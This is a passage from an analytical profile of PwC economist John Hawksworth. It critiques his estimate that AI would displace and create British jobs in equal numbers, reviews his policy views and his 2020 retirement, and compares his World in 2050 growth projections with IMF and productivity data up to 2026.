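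Hawksworth and Fertig answered that the historical figure for jobs is what remains after machines have displaced some workers, and they had already subtracted those workers separately. If they had also assumed that the extra output needed fewer people, they would have counted the same productivity gain twice. Oxford Economics and Cisco had used the same approach for the US in 2017, but assumed from the start that the two effects would cancel out. PwC thought that assumption too restrictive and calculated the net figure instead.

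The answer works for existing output but not for the extra output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI then allows 80 workers to make the same amount. If output rises by 20%, PwC's method adds 20 jobs and employment returns to 100. But if 80 workers can make 100 units, 96 can make 120, so four jobs are lost. Output would have to rise by 25% to keep all 100 workers employed, which means AI would have to add about 1.1% a year to growth instead of 0.9%.

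Applying this correction to each industry in PwC's figures turns the gain of 0.2 million jobs into a loss of about 1.2 million. This is about 3.5% of all jobs, spread over 20 years, so it does not amount to mass unemployment. But the estimate of no net effect results partly from how it was calculated.

Another problem is that the displacement effect counts only jobs that disappear altogether. AI can also help people who keep their jobs to produce more, which PwC itself expected to be common. The displacement figure doesn't allow for this growth in output, which needs few new workers.

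The two-thirds factor matters at least as much, because raising or lowering it by a tenth changes the estimated number of displaced jobs by about a million, several times the projected net gain. PwC based the factor on its "earlier probabilistic risk analysis" and acknowledged that the right figure was uncertain. Hawksworth and Fertig also applied roughly the same factor to every industry, although the legal barriers to driverless lorries are quite different from the barriers to new office software.

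### Critics and replies

The futurist David Wood raised several of these issues within days in *Serious questions over PwC's report on the impact of AI on jobs* (2018). He accepted that automation would increase profits and demand, but asked why companies would meet the demand by hiring people when they could buy more machines. The income effect creates jobs only if there are still plenty of tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

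Hawksworth gave his fullest account of the mechanism in *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing Jobs?* that September. He argued that competition would force companies to pass on most of their savings in lower prices. Households could then buy more, and companies would need more workers to meet the demand, especially in fields such as healthcare, where patients want a human touch. This explains where the demand comes from, but it answers Wood only for jobs that remain hard to automate.

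How many such jobs remain depends on how fast AI improves. PwC's February 2018 report referred readers to books by Martin Ford and Calum Chace on the argument that machines might come to do most tasks better than people. But PwC's estimates rested on what experts in 2013 had thought machines would be able to do. If computing power and AI kept improving at a compounding rate, systems in the 2030s could be far more capable than those experts had allowed for, and could take on the new jobs as well as the old ones. Wood called it irresponsible to neglect scenarios in which AI advanced rapidly.

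Wood also doubted the two-thirds factor because barriers to new technology can fall quickly. A British company that is slow to automate may speed up once its foreign rivals have automated. PwC had made a similar point in 2017, writing that the cost of robots might fall very rapidly and that nobody knew when each industry would reach its tipping point. Despite this uncertainty, the central estimate used a single factor.

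PwC's slides for the July 2018 issue also included a pessimistic scenario, in which Britain would lose 3.3 million jobs, or 9%, and an optimistic one, in which it would gain 3.7 million, or 11%. This range includes the loss of 1.2 million calculated above, and it is so wide that the gain of 0.2 million is meaningless as a forecast. MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work* called the difference "virtually negligible". Yet PwC's press release, *AI will create as many jobs as it displaces* (2018), gave the small gain in its first paragraph and left out the figures for the other two scenarios.

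### Policy views

Retraining was Hawksworth's main recommendation throughout. In 2015 he and Frey wanted more investment in education, and better transport and housing so that people could reach the new jobs. In 2017 he and Berriman put more weight on vocational training, which workers would need to keep updating. By July 2018 he and Fertig recommended a national retraining programme for older workers. They also wanted a strong competition policy, because the income effect depends on companies passing on their savings.

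Hawksworth was doubtful about Bill Gates's suggestion to tax robots that replace workers. The 2017 and February 2018 reports both covered the idea in a footnote. PwC asked why the government should tax robots when other labour-saving technologies face no such tax, and warned that a country could lose investment and productivity. The footnote did not discuss Gates's reason, which was that the state collects income tax from a worker but not from the robot that replaces one.

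His position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, changed more. In 2017 PwC objected that it would give a lot of public money to people who did not need it. PwC also argued that a generous payment might be unaffordable or discourage work, while a small one would not be an effective safety net. It noted that several countries were running trials, but thought the budget deficit and public dislike of "money for nothing" were obstacles to a national scheme in Britain.

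The February 2018 report repeated these objections but also discussed versions of universal basic income that might work. It said that governments should first gather evidence from pilot schemes and financial modelling. It also suggested making payments conditional on work, study, volunteering or caring for relatives, and raised the idea of a fund that each person could draw on for training during their working life. Conditional payments are not a universal basic income in the usual sense, so Hawksworth had not dropped his objection to paying everyone.

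In July 2018 PwC again suggested conditional payments, and proposed moving some welfare spending from pensioners to tax credits for working-age people. Hawksworth was applying to automation much the same remedy he had recommended in 2006, when he proposed in-work tax credits for people who lost out from competition with emerging economies.

Wood thought PwC had its priorities the wrong way round. He wanted governments to prepare for a time when much of the workforce could no longer earn a living from paid work, and considered training schemes a distraction. Wood and PwC disagreed because their forecasts differed. Retraining is a sensible priority if, as in PwC's central estimate, there are about as many jobs as before but in different industries. In PwC's pessimistic scenario, with 3.3 million fewer jobs, many people would retrain and still not find work.

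## Retirement in 2020 and how the projections have fared since

On 19 May 2020, during the first national lockdown, PwC released a farewell podcast in which two of Hawksworth's colleagues interviewed him. He argued that each crisis needs its own remedy. Governments in the 1970s had to fight inflation and unemployment at once. The 2008 crash pushed inflation down, so governments could respond by cutting interest rates and borrowing more. Covid was different because governments had themselves shut down much of the economy. They and central banks could still apply one lesson from the earlier crises, which was to promise to do whatever was necessary, but they had to invent the details, such as the furlough scheme.

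Hawksworth expected a deficit of more than 10% of GDP in 2020 and saw little public appetite for more austerity. He thought taxes might have to rise once the economy had fully recovered, but "definitely not" for two or three years. In *Coronavirus*, a City AM article that spring, he had suggested a temporary cut in VAT and larger tax allowances for business investment. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, soon introduced versions of both. In March 2021 Sunak announced that corporation tax would rise from 19% to 25% in April 2023, which was close to Hawksworth's timetable.

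Hawksworth's statement that inflation "isn't a problem" held up less well. It was true in May 2020, but by October 2022 inflation had reached 11.1%, driven largely by energy prices, as in the 1970s.

Hawksworth thought globalisation would return because trade raises living standards in the long run, but only after a "tricky period" of five to ten years. The large American tariff increases of 2025 fit his forecast of a tricky period, but it is not yet clear whether globalisation will return.

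He found it "a bit of a puzzle" that smartphones, AI and biotechnology had not raised productivity growth. He said businesses had perhaps avoided the risk of investing, and the pandemic might push them to invest. Some industries would then need fewer people, and those no longer needed could move into work that requires a human touch, such as health and social care, where wages could rise.

### Work since PwC

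Tax Journal now describes Hawksworth as an independent economist, but little of his work since May 2020 is on public record. His last article listed in Tax Journal's *Economics focus* was about the March 2020 Budget and dates from his time at PwC. The journalist David Smith wrote the later columns that year.

Barret Kupelian is now PwC's UK chief economist, although some online biographies, including the World Economic Forum's, still give Hawksworth the title. Kupelian has continued the *UK Economic Outlook*. In a 2024 PwC presentation, he said there was "no magic pill" for productivity and recommended an industrial strategy, more local decision-making and helping weaker firms adopt the best firms' technology.

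### The growth projections after twenty years

The tables below compare the 2006 and 2017 editions of *The World in 2050* with figures from the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. Each number is a country's GDP as a percentage of US GDP. The first table uses purchasing power parity (PPP).

| At PPP (US = 100) | 2005, as measured in 2006 | 2026, IMF | 2050, 2006 edition | 2050, 2017 edition |
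|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 76 | 136 | 143 | 172 |
| India | 30 | 59 | 100 | 129 |
| Russia | 12 | 23 | 14 | 21 |
| Brazil | 13 | 16 | 25 | 22 |
| UK | 16 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The second table uses market exchange rates. The IMF's projections for 2027 come from MercoPress's *IMF expects Brazil to become the 8th largest economy* (2026).

| At market rates (US = 100) | 2005, as measured in 2006 | 2027, IMF | 2050, 2006 edition |
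|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18 | 67 | 94 |
| India | 6 | 13 | 58 |
| Russia | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Brazil | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| UK | 18 | 13 | 15 |

Hawksworth's central claim, that the large emerging economies would overtake the rich ones at PPP, came true early. In 2026 the E7 is about 43% larger than the G7. He had expected it to be about 75% larger by 2050.

Some of the movement in the first table comes from new price surveys, which have changed the starting figures as well as the latest ones. This is clearest for Russia, whose economy has grown at about the same pace as America's since 2005, so the near doubling of its relative size is mostly a change in measurement. Growth rates are therefore a safer test of the projections.

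China's economy has grown much faster than Hawksworth projected. He expected growth to average 3.9% a year from 2005 to 2050, with the fastest growth early on. On official figures, it averaged about 7.5% a year over the first twenty years. To reach the size he projected for 2050, the economy needs to grow by an average of only about 1.1% a year over the remaining 25.

One reason is investment, which Hawksworth assumed China would cut steeply by 2025. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, puts China's share of world investment at almost 30%. Its share of world output is about 20%, so China still invests far more of its income than the rest of the world does.

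India has also grown faster than Hawksworth projected in 2006, at a little over 6% a year against 5.2%. So far China has slowed gradually and India hardly at all, without the sharp slowdown that Pritchett and Summers warned of in 2014. This counts in Hawksworth's favour, though twelve years is a short time in which to test an argument about growth over decades.

Hawksworth's projection for Brazil was clearly too high. He projected growth of 3.9% a year, but a deep recession in 2015 and 2016 helped hold it to about 2%. The 2017 edition's lower figures were closer.

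That edition's main error was to underestimate the United States, whose productivity growth forecast PwC had just lowered. By 2026, the US economy, adjusted for inflation, was about the size PwC had projected for 2030. PwC overestimated Britain, which it expected to be the fastest-growing G7 economy up to 2050, at 1.9% a year. Britain has grown by a little over 1% a year since 2016, more slowly than the US and Canada.

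According to MoneyWeek's *The steps Britain must take to secure its post-Brexit future*, the claim that drew most attention at the time was that Britain could outgrow most other large EU countries in the long run. Since 2016, Britain has grown faster than Germany, more slowly than Spain and at about the same pace as France and Italy.

### Why the market-rate projections did worse

In 2017 PwC expected China to become the largest economy at market exchange rates before 2030, which now looks very unlikely. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) cites IMF figures for 2026 GDP of $32.6 trillion for the US and $21.6 trillion for China. MercoPress reported that the IMF expects the US to stay in first place until at least 2031.

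China grew quickly enough to meet Hawksworth's projection, but he was wrong to expect its exchange rate to keep climbing towards PPP. The rate did climb for some years, and in 2021 China's economy reached about three-quarters of the size of the US economy at market rates. That ratio then fell to two-thirds, even though China was still growing faster, because prices rose much more in the US and the yuan did not offset the difference.

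India is harder for the theory to explain. In 2005 its economy was a fifth as large at market exchange rates as at PPP. After two decades of rapid growth the ratio is still about a fifth, though Hawksworth had expected it to be more than half by 2050.

As a result, the E7 remains well behind the G7 at market rates. Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey are outside the IMF's top eleven for 2027. Even if each were as large as Canada, in eleventh place, the E7 would be only about 70% of the G7's size. Hawksworth warned in 2006 that the market-rate version of the result was fragile, and he was right to prefer PPP for measuring output. But a company that followed his advice to value its future sales in India at market rates would have overestimated them.

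It is too early to judge the projected rankings for 2050. The 2017 edition projected that India would overtake the US at PPP by 2040, which would require India to grow about 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the US. India has grown about four points a year faster since 2005, so the date is plausible if it can keep up that pace for another fourteen years.

The World Inequality Lab has more recently projected that India will pass China in its share of world output by 2060, according to Outlook Business' *India to surpass China in share of global GDP by 2060*. If both countries kept growing after 2050 at the rates PwC projected in 2017 for 2030 to 2050, India would also pass China, in about 2065.

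### The automation estimates: timing

PwC estimated that only 2% of British jobs were at high risk in the first wave of automation, up to the early 2020s. That is about 700,000 jobs, too few to distinguish from normal turnover in the labour market, especially during a pandemic. Britain had more jobs in 2025 than in 2018.

The second wave, which raised the figure to 20% by the late 2020s, is a better test. It underestimated how much office work machines would technically be able to do. From late 2022 ordinary users had chatbots that could draft letters, summarise documents and write code, and AI agents now complete long tasks with little supervision.

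Companies have been slower to change how they operate. Nearly half of British businesses use AI in some form, but only about one in twenty use it extensively, according to the Resolution Foundation's *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (2026). Hawksworth was therefore right to separate what could be automated from what would be, but the third that he and Fertig deducted for barriers to adoption looks much too small for the 2020s.

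The gains in output from AI have also been slower than they assumed. Their estimate of no net job losses relied on AI adding about 0.9% a year to growth. The Bank of England estimates that AI raised productivity at the firms it surveyed by about 0.5% over three years, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, according to Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?*. PwC separately estimated that AI could contribute around 10% of British GDP by 2030, which would now require far faster gains.

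Productivity shows signs of improving. The Resolution Foundation used tax data to estimate that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7% a year in the previous two. The improvement covered 12 of 19 main sectors and came almost entirely from workers producing more within each sector. A widely useful technology would be expected to produce this pattern, but the think tank judged that it was probably too early to credit AI because so few firms use it heavily.

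More recent official figures are stronger still. Economics Observatory reports that output per hour was 2.5% higher in July to September 2026 than a year earlier. Economists at Morgan Stanley linked the improvement to high-value services, especially technology. If AI turns out to be responsible, what Hawksworth hoped for in 2020 will have come true several years after the pandemic.

It is too early to tell from the job figures whether losses and gains will balance, because PwC's estimate runs to 2037. Britain has not seen mass unemployment from AI, which is consistent with PwC's central scenario but also with most of the disruption being yet to happen.

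### The order of the waves and the risk to graduates

PwC expected machines to take over data analysis first, then clerical work, and manual work and driving last. The broad order has held. Computers still do far more of the work in offices than on building sites or in care homes. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the British government planned to bring its main self-driving vehicle law fully into force only in late 2027. PwC expected this last stage in the mid-2030s, so it is too early to call the date wrong.

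PwC's sequence of automation waves did not account for AI's progress with language. Modern AI systems learned from ordinary text and computer code, not just the spreadsheet data of PwC's first wave, so they became useful for legal drafting, consultancy and programming long before robots could clean a hotel room.

A 2023 Department for Education study of language models undermines PwC's finding that education was the best protection against automation. It found nearly the opposite, that workers with higher qualifications tended to be in the jobs most exposed to AI. PwC's model relied on expert judgements from 2013, which treated creative and social skills as major obstacles to automation.

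Jobs exposed to AI are not necessarily at risk, since a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may keep the job and take on more clients. PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025), which analysed close to a billion job advertisements worldwide, found that jobs grew by 38% between 2019 and 2024 in occupations more exposed to AI and by 65% in those less exposed. The growth in the more exposed occupations supports this hopeful view, but their slower growth could also mean that AI is starting to reduce demand for some workers.

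British evidence suggests that people are finding it harder to start professional careers. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found in 2025 that firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI had cut employment relative to other firms, with the largest cuts in junior posts. According to the Resolution Foundation, the number of jobs in occupations with below-median pay grew 2 percentage points faster in the year to April 2025 than the number in occupations with above-median pay, the reverse of what PwC's estimates would have suggested. One year's figures are weak evidence, however, and higher interest rates and a weak economy also discouraged professional firms from hiring.

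Hawksworth's expectation about care work has been more accurate. Employment in health and social care has grown strongly since 2019. But much of that growth is due to public spending and recruitment from abroad, and there is little sign so far of displaced office workers moving into care.
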